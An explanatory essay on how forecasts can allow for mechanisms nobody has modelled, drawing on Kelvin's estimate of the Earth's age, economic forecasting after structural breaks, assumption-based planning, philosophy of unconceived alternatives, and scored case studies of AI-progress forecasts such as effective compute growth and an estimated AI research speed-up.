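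This approach covers routes to AGI that nobody has thought of, because it does not describe any route. But it also leaves out all evidence about how close AI has come. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI, through the end of 2026, lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI advanced faster in those years than most forecasters had expected. Davidson acknowledged the omission, which in 2021 he thought made his near-term probabilities too high because AI was then so far from AGI. It now makes them too low.

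His alternative trials also give reason to doubt the model in which breaks occur at a constant rate. If breaks depend on research effort rather than time, they should become more frequent as effort grows.

### Kinds not yet seen

A forecaster might also want to know how likely it is that the next break will come from a new kind of mechanism. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't caught yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *n* observations include *n*<sub>1</sub> kinds that appeared exactly once, then

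$$P(\text{next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If an ecologist catches 100 butterflies and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the next butterfly has about a 12% chance of belonging to a new species. If one of the 100 is set aside at random, the chance that its species is missing from the other 99 is exactly 12%. The next butterfly is compared with 100 others instead of 99, so its chance of being new is nearly the same.

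The formula works for butterflies because biologists mostly agree on where one species ends and another begins, but mechanisms have no such boundaries. For example, six past failures (Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun, Castle Bravo, Hubbert's oil curve, the planet Vulcan, and the trains that disturbed the LEP collider) each had a different physical cause. Sorted by cause, *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is 6/6, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next failure will have a new cause. If the same failures are sorted into checkable assumptions (the Earth, Bravo and Hubbert) and processes that nobody had considered (the Sun, Vulcan and the trains), each kind appears three times, and the formula gives a zero chance of a new kind.

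The formula also assumes that observations come at random from a fixed population. Butterflies in a forest roughly fit this assumption over a season. Breaks in AI trends fit it less well, because research keeps creating new mechanisms and people who list past surprises tend to choose memorable ones. With only two or three breaks in AI, the Good–Turing estimate mostly reflects how the forecaster sorted them into types.

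### What economists learned

Economic forecasters have longer records. Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that leaving something out of a model does not by itself make its forecasts fail. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that if an omitted influence keeps varying around the same average, the fitted model already accounts for that average. Its forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but no less accurate than its past record would suggest. However, if the average of the thing being forecast shifts, even a model that described the past perfectly will err in the same direction period after period, because it keeps predicting a return to the old average.

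AI trends also include the effects of mechanisms that forecasters did not model. Better training data helped to raise capabilities for years, and a forecaster could extrapolate the overall trend without knowing this. The omission causes errors when the gains from data speed up or run out. But forecasters can leave out a steady mechanism in this way only if they fit their model to past values of the quantity they are predicting. Kelvin had no earlier ages of the Earth to fit, so leaving out convection made his estimate wrong even without a break in trend.

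Forecasters can rarely predict the break itself. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists six conditions for doing so, including that relevant information exists, is available in time, and is already included in a model of the right form.

#### Correcting with the last error

A common remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If growth was two points below the forecast last quarter, the forecaster subtracts two points from this quarter's forecast. After a lasting shift, this removes the bias, but it also carries last quarter's random noise into the new forecast.

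Suppose that errors are independent apart from the shift, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average shifts by δ. Adding a fraction γ of the last error gives a mean squared error of

$$(1+\gamma^2)\,\sigma^2 + (1-\gamma)^2\,\delta^2$$

The table shows its square root, the typical error, as a multiple of σ.

| Size of the shift | No correction | Half of the last error | All of the last error |
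|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 1σ | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 2σ | 2.24 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 3σ | 3.16 | 1.87 | 1.41 |

Fully correcting a forecast makes the typical error 41% larger when nothing has shifted, but less than half as large after a shift of three standard deviations. Making half the correction adds much less error when nothing has shifted, and still removes half the bias after a shift.

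Castle, Clements and Hendry found that correction can improve or worsen forecasts of British data. For annual GDP growth from 2008 to mid-2011, a period that included a deep recession, correction cut a simple model's typical error from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. Unemployment had no such shift from 2009 to 2014, and correction raised one model's typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10, though that comparison covers only six years. Averaging all the models was not among the two best methods in either case.

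*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) recommends adding about half of the last error to an average of forecasts. In a well-known example using forecasts of air travel in 1953, averaging two methods cut the mean squared error from 188 for the better method to 150, and the correction cut it to 103. But the gains largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. In simulations where errors stopped persisting from one period to the next, the half correction raised the mean squared error after the change by about 11%.

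#### Corrections for AI forecasts

After a break in trend, a forecaster of AI progress has to correct the growth rate as well as the level. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a forecast that kept the old growth rate after April 2024 would have been 0.34 units too low after a year. Adding that amount to the next year's forecast would still leave it 0.34 units too low, because capability was now growing faster. Using the latest growth rate removes the error, but growth measured over a few months is noisy.

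The latest observation may also be wrong. Castle, Clements and Hendry point out that a break in the most recent data point looks exactly like a measurement error, but a forecaster should carry a real break forward and ignore an error. METR's estimate of November 2026 poses this problem because it was so uncertain. More data would help to show whether it was a break or an error. In Ho and colleagues' simulations with moderate noise, a doubling in the pace of progress took two or three months to detect.

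Corrections of this kind suit forecasts of next quarter's benchmark scores, because forecasters can measure their errors regularly. They cannot measure the error in a predicted date for AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes. Before then, they can correct the growth rates used to calculate the date, but not the estimate of how much compute AGI requires, which no benchmark score measures directly.

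## What can be done about mechanisms nobody has thought of?

Forecasters can find some missing mechanisms by replacing a model's assumptions one at a time and recalculating the forecast. This works only for alternatives that somebody can describe, and philosophers have found no general rule for how much probability to leave for the rest. But a decision often doesn't depend on that probability, because some plans turn out tolerably well whether AI arrives early or late.

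### Testing the assumptions

Perry kept Kelvin's physics, replaced one assumption and recalculated. A forecaster can turn this into a routine:

1. List the assumptions that the answer depends on.
2. Replace each one with an alternative that is physically possible, even if it seems unlikely.
3. Recalculate the answer each time.
4. Rank the assumptions by how far the answer moves.

England, Molnar and Richter, in American Scientist, list three assumptions that Kelvin added to the conservation of energy: that the Earth's interior is rigid, that its physical properties are the same throughout, and that no undiscovered source of energy exists. Without knowing any nuclear physics, he could have tested how much his results depended on the third assumption by adding a heat source of unspecified origin to his calculations. In a rigid Earth, even a source as large as radioactivity barely changes the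 calculated age. But the Sun's calculated age is proportional to its store of energy, so a store a hundred times larger raises the estimate from 30 million years to 3 billion. Kelvin would have learned that his figure for the Sun depended heavily on there being no unknown source, while his figure for the Earth hardly did. The effect of an unknown mechanism can be tested in this way if it would act through a quantity the model already contains.

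Suppose a compute-based forecast assumes that, as of December 2026, some capability needs eight more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the capability arrives after 6.8 years, in late 2033. The table changes one assumption at a time. The compute slowdown follows the forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*, and the other alternatives are illustrative.

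| Assumption | Alternative | Years to wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing fivefold a year | It grows 1.4-fold a year after 2028 | 11.1 | +4.3 |
| AI does not speed up research | Algorithmic progress doubles its pace with every two orders of magnitude of effective compute | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| Returns to research are fixed | Algorithmic progress halves its pace every three years | 8.9 | +2.1 |
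| Only training compute matters | Longer reasoning replaces two orders of magnitude of it | 5.1 | −1.7 |
| One efficiency factor applies at every scale | Algorithms improve only as training runs grow | 6.8 | 0 |

(Pace here means orders of magnitude gained per year.)

The last assumption seems to matter little only because that row has training runs still growing fivefold a year. If compute growth also slows after 2028, the wait is 25 years, until 2051, though neither change alone takes the date past 2038. A forecaster therefore has to test assumptions in pairs as well as singly, and five assumptions make ten pairs.

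Some mechanisms partly cancel each other out. If AI speeds up research as in the second row, the compute slowdown delays the capability by less than four months. This calculation also assumes that research can continue without more compute for experiments, which should be tested too.

### Warning signs

The ranking shows which assumptions matter, but not which are likely to fail. A planning method that RAND developed for the US Army covers both. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, which became less useful when the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning period. Steady growth in compute is both important and vulnerable, since investors can stop paying for it. METR's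 findings suggest that the assumption of no help from AI has already failed.

For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, planners look for warning signs, called signposts. They also take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates these with a dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

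In the compute forecast, quarterly sales of AI chips could give warning of a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising a forecast of late arrival if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if more than half of AI research is automated. But they advise against tying automatic responses to such signs. AI systems have already passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it.

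Dewar recommends giving outsiders a list and telling them it contains all the important assumptions the planners could think of, because a newcomer often adds an obvious one that is missing. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility, but the warning made it less of a surprise. This evidence is anecdotal, and Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

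Independent evidence can also show that something is missing before anyone knows what it is. The conflict between Kelvin's final estimate and the geologists' figures was a reason to test the assumptions on both sides, even though it did not show who was wrong.

### Can anyone list all the alternatives?

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists usually cannot think of all the plausible explanations for what they observe. Yet they often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered every plausible one. Kelvin reasoned this way about the source of the Sun's energy when he ruled out chemical energy and settled on gravity.

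Kyle Stanford infers from the history of science that today's best theories probably have rivals nobody has imagined. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of mechanics, which passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined. Stanford's most detailed cases come from the study of heredity. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and never considered that inherited material might cause both.

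Philip Kitcher answers worries of this kind by saying that critics should produce a rival theory, and scientists will then consider whether it threatens their confidence. This is reasonable advice for scientists who can wait, but it would not have helped Kelvin, because in 1862 nobody could have offered him nuclear fusion as a rival explanation of sunlight.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford's cases show only the limits of individuals. A large scientific community with enough time may find alternatives that Darwin missed, and in these cases it found them fairly quickly. That is a good reason to have many people test a forecast's assumptions. But a forecaster needs the alternative before the date of the forecast, and physicists took decades to discover what powers the Sun.

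Ruhmkorff (2011) argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford's sample is biased, which seems the strongest objection. The sample contains only theories that scientists later replaced, so it is no surprise that each had a rival nobody had thought of. Nobody can add a case without such a rival, because nobody can confirm that a current theory has none. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to confirm that any place has none. Even so, he argues in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that people who believe current theories need some evidence that plausible rivals are unlikely to exist.

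Other critics doubt that the argument is new. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, treats it as a version of the older argument that present theories will probably prove false because past ones did. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report that Juha Saatsi also finds it less novel than Stanford suggests.

Forecasters can accept Ruhmkorff's objection and still worry about missing mechanisms. Studies of how often error bars miss the true value include successes as well as failures, so they avoid the problem with Stanford's sample. But forecasters don't need a true theory, because an unimagined alternative spoils a forecast only if it substantially changes the quantity being forecast. Newton's theory, for example, predicted the positions of the planets almost perfectly despite having an unimagined rival in general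 relativity.

### Adding a new possibility

When somebody does think of a new mechanism, the forecaster has to give it some probability, but Bayes' rule only moves probability between possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed keeping the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions when a new one is added. If two explanations had probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a third is given 20%, the first two become 48% and 32%. The rule doesn't determine what probability the third should get. The philosopher Richard Bradley has defended a general version of the rule.

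*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two apparent counterexamples to this rule. In the first, you hear someone singing in the shower of a flat. You think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

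Suppose the new possibility deserves 20% in each case. These are the natural answers.

| Example | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord, 40% | Bob, 40% | Another tenant, 20% |
| Coin | Heads, 50% | Lion, 30% | Stonehenge, 20% |

Keeping the proportions works for the singer, but for the coin it would reduce the probability of heads to 40%, which is wrong because the coin is fair. The two cases have the same formal structure, so a rule based only on that structure cannot give the right answer in both. If the proportions must be kept for every description of the possibilities, the rule fails for the singer as well, because "Bob" and "a tenant" both started at 50% and would have to stay equal, giving any other tenant a probability of zero.

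AI forecasters face the same choice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that bigger versions of today's systems will reach some capability by 2035, and a 50% chance that nothing will. A colleague then describes a new route, which seems to deserve 20%. If the forecaster got the original 50% by assessing the one known route, the case is like the singer, and the total chance of reaching the capability by 2035 rises to 60%. If the 50% came from a general trend that holds whatever methods developers use, the case is like the coin, so the total stays at 50% and the known route falls to 30%.

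Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that no general rule exists. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you. This new possibility explains what you saw, so an affair becomes less likely relative to ordinary friendship. Steele and Stefánsson consider this change perfectly rational.

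A forecaster who has already reserved some probability for a catch-all can instead draw on that reserve. Suppose the initial probabilities were 45% for the known route, 45% for no arrival and 10% for anything else. If a new route deserves 6%, the forecaster can take it from the reserve without changing the other two. De Canson defends this approach in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, treating the new possibility as a part of the catch-all that the forecaster can now describe. Critics reply that nobody has a sensible way to set the catch-all's probability. Past error rates give forecasters a rough basis for it. But if the new route deserves 20%, the reserve is too small, and the forecaster must again decide which other probabilities to reduce.

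Steele and Stefánsson accept a catch-all for people who expect to be surprised. People can reasonably expect a surprise in a new or complicated situation, such as the spread of a new technology, without being able to say what it will be. Their main example is cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour this under every outcome anyone can describe, but still reject it because something unforeseen could happen.

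### Choosing a plan without a single probability

Some decisions do not require a precise probability for unknown mechanisms. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Suppose an agency must decide in December 2026 when a system for testing dangerous AI models has to be ready. The arrival dates from the assumption tests were spring 2030, late 2033 and 2051. The table shows the total cost of four plans in made-up units, including a loss of 100 if AI arrives before the system is ready.

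| Plan | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2033 | Arrival in 2051 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed, ready by the end of 2029 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Build at a normal pace, ready by the end of 2032 | 120 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Wait, ready by the end of 2040 | 110 | 110 | 10 | 90 |
| Prepare now, finish when warning signs appear | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The first two plans cost more if AI arrives late, because the agency has to replace outdated equipment. The last plan costs more if AI arrives early, because the agency has to rush to finish. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the same arrival date. Preparing now and finishing later is never the cheapest plan, but its regret never exceeds 20 units.

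#### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a larger version of this comparison, called robust decision making. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Analysts then look for what a plan's failures have in common and change the plan to address it. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

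In the example, the search would soon show that the last plan depends on a timely warning. If AI arrives in 2030 without one, the plan costs 130 and its regret is 90. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic left its August 2026 estimate of the research speed-up out of its public report. The agency could improve the plan by requiring AI companies to report such estimates promptly.

#### Probability ranges

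Another approach is to give each arrival date a range of probabilities and check whether one plan has the lowest average cost throughout. Building at full speed beats preparing now only if

$$p_{\text{early}} > \tfrac{1}{3} + p_{\text{late}}$$

where the two probabilities are those of arrival in 2030 and in 2051. Suppose the agency puts early arrival between 10% and 40%, and late arrival between 20% and 50%. The condition then never holds, and preparing now also beats the other two plans everywhere in these ranges. Forecasters who disagree about the date can therefore agree on the plan. With wider ranges there may be no single winner, and the agency would need a further rule, such as choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case average.

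#### Info-gap analysis

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis, which starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan fails. The robustness of plan *q* is

$$\hat{h}(q) = \max\{\,h : q \text{ meets the requirement for every error up to } h\,\}$$

If the testing system must be ready before AI arrives, and the best estimate for AI's arrival is late 2033, building at full speed would have the system ready even if AI arrived almost four years early, while building at a normal pace leaves a margin of less than one year. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely either error is.

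This method's weakness is that it measures errors from the best estimate, which may itself come from a model with the wrong form. A plan that could tolerate a tenfold error in Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 98 million years old would still have failed, because the estimate was too low by a factor of 46.

#### Hidden probabilities

Critics object that these methods hide judgements about probability in the choice of scenarios, and the example supports them. If the agency adds early arrival without warning to its list, the largest regret from preparing now rises from 20 to 90, and building at full speed becomes the best choice. The agency has not said how likely that scenario is, but it has to decide whether the scenario is plausible enough to include. It could also add more and more extreme scenarios. Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to catastrophic possibilities can justify almost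 any amount of spending on precautions.

The agency can make the hidden judgement explicit by calculating how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. Suppose it gives early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Preparing now has the lower average cost unless warning fails in more than 57% of early arrivals. Arguing about whether the true figure is above or below 57% is easier than agreeing on an exact probability. But this calculation, too, covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include.

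## How do the methods compare on forecasts whose outcomes are known?

No method does best on every past forecast. For Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, heavier tails or a small catch-all weight raise the probability given to the true age from about four in a million to 1% or 2%, and would have made the forecast only slightly worse if Kelvin had been right. Adding Perry's model raises it to 10%, but this requires somebody to have thought of that model. The record of AI forecasters is short. Most have underestimated progress since 2022, though the scenario *AI 2027* predicted too much for 2025.

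### Scoring a forecast

If 8 of a forecaster's 10 intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 80%, which is too low for intervals meant to contain it 90% of the time. But anyone can get full coverage by giving very wide intervals, so sharpness, or how narrow the intervals are, matters too. Width can be measured as the ratio of an interval's upper end to its lower end. For example, an interval from 24 to 400 million years spans a factor of 400/24 ≈ 17.

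The logarithmic score combines the two. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so an 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score. If the real chance is 70%, reporting 70% scores −0.61 on average, while reporting 90% scores −0.76.

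Many studies instead use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The prompts in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divide it into calibration (events happen as often as the forecasts imply) and resolution (events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't). The Brier score is a poor test of how well forecasts allow for missing mechanisms because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00 (lower is better), but logarithmic scores of −4.6 and −13.8.

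For a quantity such as an age, the score uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the true value. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, when the truth is *z* standard deviations from the centre, it is

$$-\ln\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{z^2}{2}$$

### The age of the Earth

Kelvin gave a range for the Earth's age but no probability. Suppose that 24 to 400 million years was a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale. (His own paper has 20 million as the lower end, but the modern figure of 24 puts the centre at 98 million, the age he printed.) In natural logarithms the interval runs from 3.18 to 5.99. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation is

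$$\sigma = \frac{5.99 - 3.18}{2 \times 1.645} = 0.855$$

or a factor of about 2.4. The logarithm of the true age, 4,500 million years, is 8.41, and the centre is at 4.58. The truth is therefore (8.41 − 4.58)/0.855 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations out. A bell curve gives an age at least that great a chance of about four in a million.

To leave less room for hindsight, the comparison uses the same settings for all three forecasts:

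- The heavier-tailed curve is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, with the original standard deviation as its scale.
- The catch-all puts 10% on a bell curve with the same centre and five times the width.
- The discrepancy term is as large as the stated uncertainty, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2.
- The mixture gives half the weight to one rival model with the same proportional spread.

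The competing model for the Earth's age is the simplified version of Perry's model, centred on 2.2 billion years. The last column of the table shows how much each method would have lowered the average score if Kelvin's curve had been right.

| Method | 90% interval (million years) | Chance of 4.5 billion years or more | Logarithmic score | Average cost if Kelvin's curve was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
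| Kelvin's range alone | 24–400 | 0.0004% | −10.8 | 0 |
| Student's *t* | 13–730 | 1.0% | −4.9 | 0.07 |
| Catch-all weight | 16–590 | 1.9% | −5.1 | 0.05 |
| Discrepancy term | 13–720 | 0.08% | −6.1 | 0.10 |
| Mixture with Perry's model | 33–6,600 | 10% | −1.8 | 0.60 |

The *t* curve and the discrepancy term have almost the same 90% interval, but the *t* curve assigns the true age thirteen times the probability. This difference comes entirely from the tails. But part of the *t* curve's improvement over Kelvin's curve comes from its wider interval. A *t* curve narrowed to fit Kelvin's original interval of 24 to 400 million years would assign the true age a probability of 1 in 260.

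The last column shows how much each method worsens the score when the original curve is right. Switching to the *t* curve worsens it by 0.07 then but improves it by 5.9 in this case, so the switch improves the average score if a miss this bad happens more than about once in 85 forecasts. In Bailey's nuclear data, 3.3% of disagreements were beyond five standard uncertainties, which is well above that rate. When the original curve is right, the mixture worsens the score by about nine times as much as the *t* curve, because nearly half its weight goes to ages that Kelvin's model almost rules out.

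Of the calculated intervals, only the mixture's contains the true age. The catch-all puts about 1% probability on ages above 20 billion years. A careful forecaster in Kelvin's day could have corrected this, because Kelvin's 1865 argument about heat loss excluded those ages.

#### What a forecaster could have known

In 1862 nobody had counted how often the true value falls outside scientists' error bars, so there was no evidence for choosing the tails or the catch-all weight. There was a little evidence for setting the discrepancy term. Darwin's figure for the Weald alone was three times Kelvin's central age for the whole planet, which suggests a gap of about the size assumed here, but a single comparison is weak evidence for a standard deviation.

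The mixture's good score should count only from 1895, when Perry published the rival model, even though the mathematics was available in 1862. The score also depends on which rival is included. If the second model had been King's, with a rigid interior and an age of 24 million years, the mixture would have scored −11.5, worse than Kelvin's curve alone.

An assumption test produces a set of answers rather than a probability, so it has no logarithmic score. Replacing Kelvin's rigid interior with a mixed one under a 50-kilometre lid gives an age of the Earth of 2.2 billion years. Also using the lowest temperature gradient he had, about 17 °C per kilometre, gives 4.3 billion. The assumption test comes closer to the true age than any other method, and it would have shown Kelvin which assumption to investigate.

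A break rate does not apply here, because there was no earlier series of ages in which to count breaks.

### The growth of effective compute

Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She used single numbers for the growth rates, so scoring her forecast as an interval requires assuming a width. The sources she describes in the passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten suggest one. One study found that the compute needed for a fixed task halved every 16 months, and a colleague's summary of an older study gave 13 to 36 months.

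Suppose that 13 to 36 months was a 90% interval, and that total growth, measured in orders of magnitude a year, was uncertain by the same factor of 1.66 either way. The central forecast of 3.6-fold growth a year is 0.56 orders of magnitude, so the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.93, or from 2.2-fold to 8.4-fold growth. The measured rate of 1.03 is two standard deviations above the central forecast. The rival forecast in the mixture uses the 16-month figure, without Cotra's downward adjustment. That figure was available in 2020 and gives total growth of 4.7-fold a year.

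| Method | Chance of 10.7-fold growth or more | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed interval alone | 2.3% | −1.72 |
| Student's *t* | 7% | −1.51 |
| Catch-all weight | 6% | −1.69 |
| Discrepancy term | 8% | −1.08 |
| Mixture with the unadjusted study | 5% | −1.08 |

This time the discrepancy term beats both heavy-tailed methods, because at two standard deviations a moderately wider curve is higher than one that puts its extra probability at the extremes. The catch-all hardly helps. A forecaster who does not know whether the next error will be moderate or extreme has some reason to use a curve that is both wider and heavier-tailed.

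The assumption test does badly. Even the fastest halving time in Cotra's sources, 13 months, gives algorithmic progress of only 1.9 times a year, and multiplying that by her 2.8 for compute gives 5.3. No evidence in those sources supported threefold algorithmic progress a year. A test could have shown that the rate mattered and that nobody had measured it for language models, but a forecaster would have had to try a value outside the evidence to reach the right answer. A break rate would not have helped much either, because it allows for later changes in trend, and the main error was in the growth rate from the start.

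The measured figure is uncertain. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the lower bound of Epoch AI's 80% interval, total growth was 7.2-fold, which is within the assumed interval.

### The AI speed-up estimated in November 2026

The third outcome is only an estimate: Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from METR's findings. Their most aggressive August forecast had given a speed-up at least that large a probability below 4%. On a bell curve, a probability of exactly 4% would put the estimate 1.75 standard deviations above the centre. Kwa's eight-parameter model, the rival in the mixture, reached such a speed-up only at extreme settings, so it contributes almost nothing to the mixture's forecast of this outcome.

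| Method | Chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more |
|---|---|
| August forecast alone | 4% |
| Student's *t* | 9% |
| Catch-all weight | 7% |
| Discrepancy term | 11% |
| Mixture with Kwa's model | 2% |
| Break rate | About 10% |

The mixture makes the forecast worse, because the feedback from AI to research was too weak in both models. The break rate assumes that a forecaster in October 2025 counted Alexander's two breaks since 2010. That gives a 14% chance of another break within a year, and a three-quarters chance that such a break would be an acceleration. But the break rate covers changes of trend from any cause, so it measures something slightly different from the other rows.

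One post did test the relevant assumption beforehand. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Accepting that figure would have brought the post's median date for an Automated Coder forward from four years away to 1.3 years. This alternative assumption, published seven months early, gave nearly the right answer, but the post called it "very unlikely" and its best guess was a labour speed-up of only 1.55.

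The link between labour and progress is also uncertain. Cotra estimates that labour must now speed up around tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. She reasons that compute for experiments limits what extra labour can achieve, and that new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12, which is consistent with her estimate, though people may overrate how much their tools help them.

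The estimate may also give AI too much credit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, progress should now be about four times as fast as it was originally, but each company has sped up only once. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and the August forecast of AI's effect would then have been right. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so outsiders cannot decide between the two explanations.

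### What each method needs and costs

The sharpness figures in this table are the widths of the 90% intervals for the Earth's age, compared with 17-fold for Kelvin's own.

| Method | What it needs | Failures it addresses | Cost in sharpness | How easily it can be abused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier tails | A tail shape, ideally from past errors | All three kinds, without showing which occurred | Interval spans 56-fold | Not very: the centre stays put |
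| Catch-all weight | A weight and a fallback forecast | All three kinds, if the fallback is wide enough | 36-fold | Easily: a chosen fallback can pull the forecast anywhere |
| Discrepancy term | Measured gaps between model and reality | Wrong assumptions and unknown processes that already affect the data | 53-fold | Easily: it can absorb any misfit |
| Model mixture | A rival model that contains the missing process | Wrong assumptions that someone has questioned | 200-fold | Fairly easily: near-copies of a favoured model add to its weight |
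| Break rate | A long record and a fixed definition of a break | New or overlooked processes that change a trend | Depends on the size of past breaks | Easily: the definition can change the chance several times over |
| Assumption test | A list of assumptions, with an alternative for each | Wrong assumptions that someone could have checked | None until someone adds probabilities | Fairly easily: the alternatives can all point one way |

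If a number may be wrong, giving it a wide enough range is still the protection that worsens scores the least. Only heavier tails and the catch-all offer any protection against a process that nobody has thought of and that has left no trace in the data, but they make scores slightly worse in all other cases.

### Hindsight

Choosing the settings after seeing the outcome can make almost any method look good. With two degrees of freedom instead of three, the *t* curve gives the Earth's true age a 2.3% chance, and with ten it gives about 1 in 1,700. Using the same settings for all three forecasts limits this problem but does not remove it, because all three are famous for being wrong. If the outcome had been near the centre of a forecast, all of these methods would have lowered the score.

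Tests of AI forecasting systems have a similar problem, because a language model may have read about an event during training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls this foreknowledge bias. The paper adds that if nobody collects good human forecasts when the questions are written, nobody can obtain them later for comparison.

Forecasts that are dated and left unchanged avoid most of this. The AI Futures Project's website keeps the August 2026 version of its forecast, so the probability of under 4% was already fixed when METR's report came out. But the forecasters still had to convert METR's findings into a quantity their model predicts, and they did that after seeing the result.

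Even a published forecast can score differently depending on which version is graded and how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their April 2025 model. But the graph they had published with the forecast contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace it showed. When grouped by category, their quantitative predictions came true at 58 to 66% of the expected pace, while the median over individual predictions was 84%.

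### How accurate have AI forecasters been?

The largest test with fixed deadlines began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) entered a tournament about risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than both groups expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

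The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. In late 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The score was already 53% at the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

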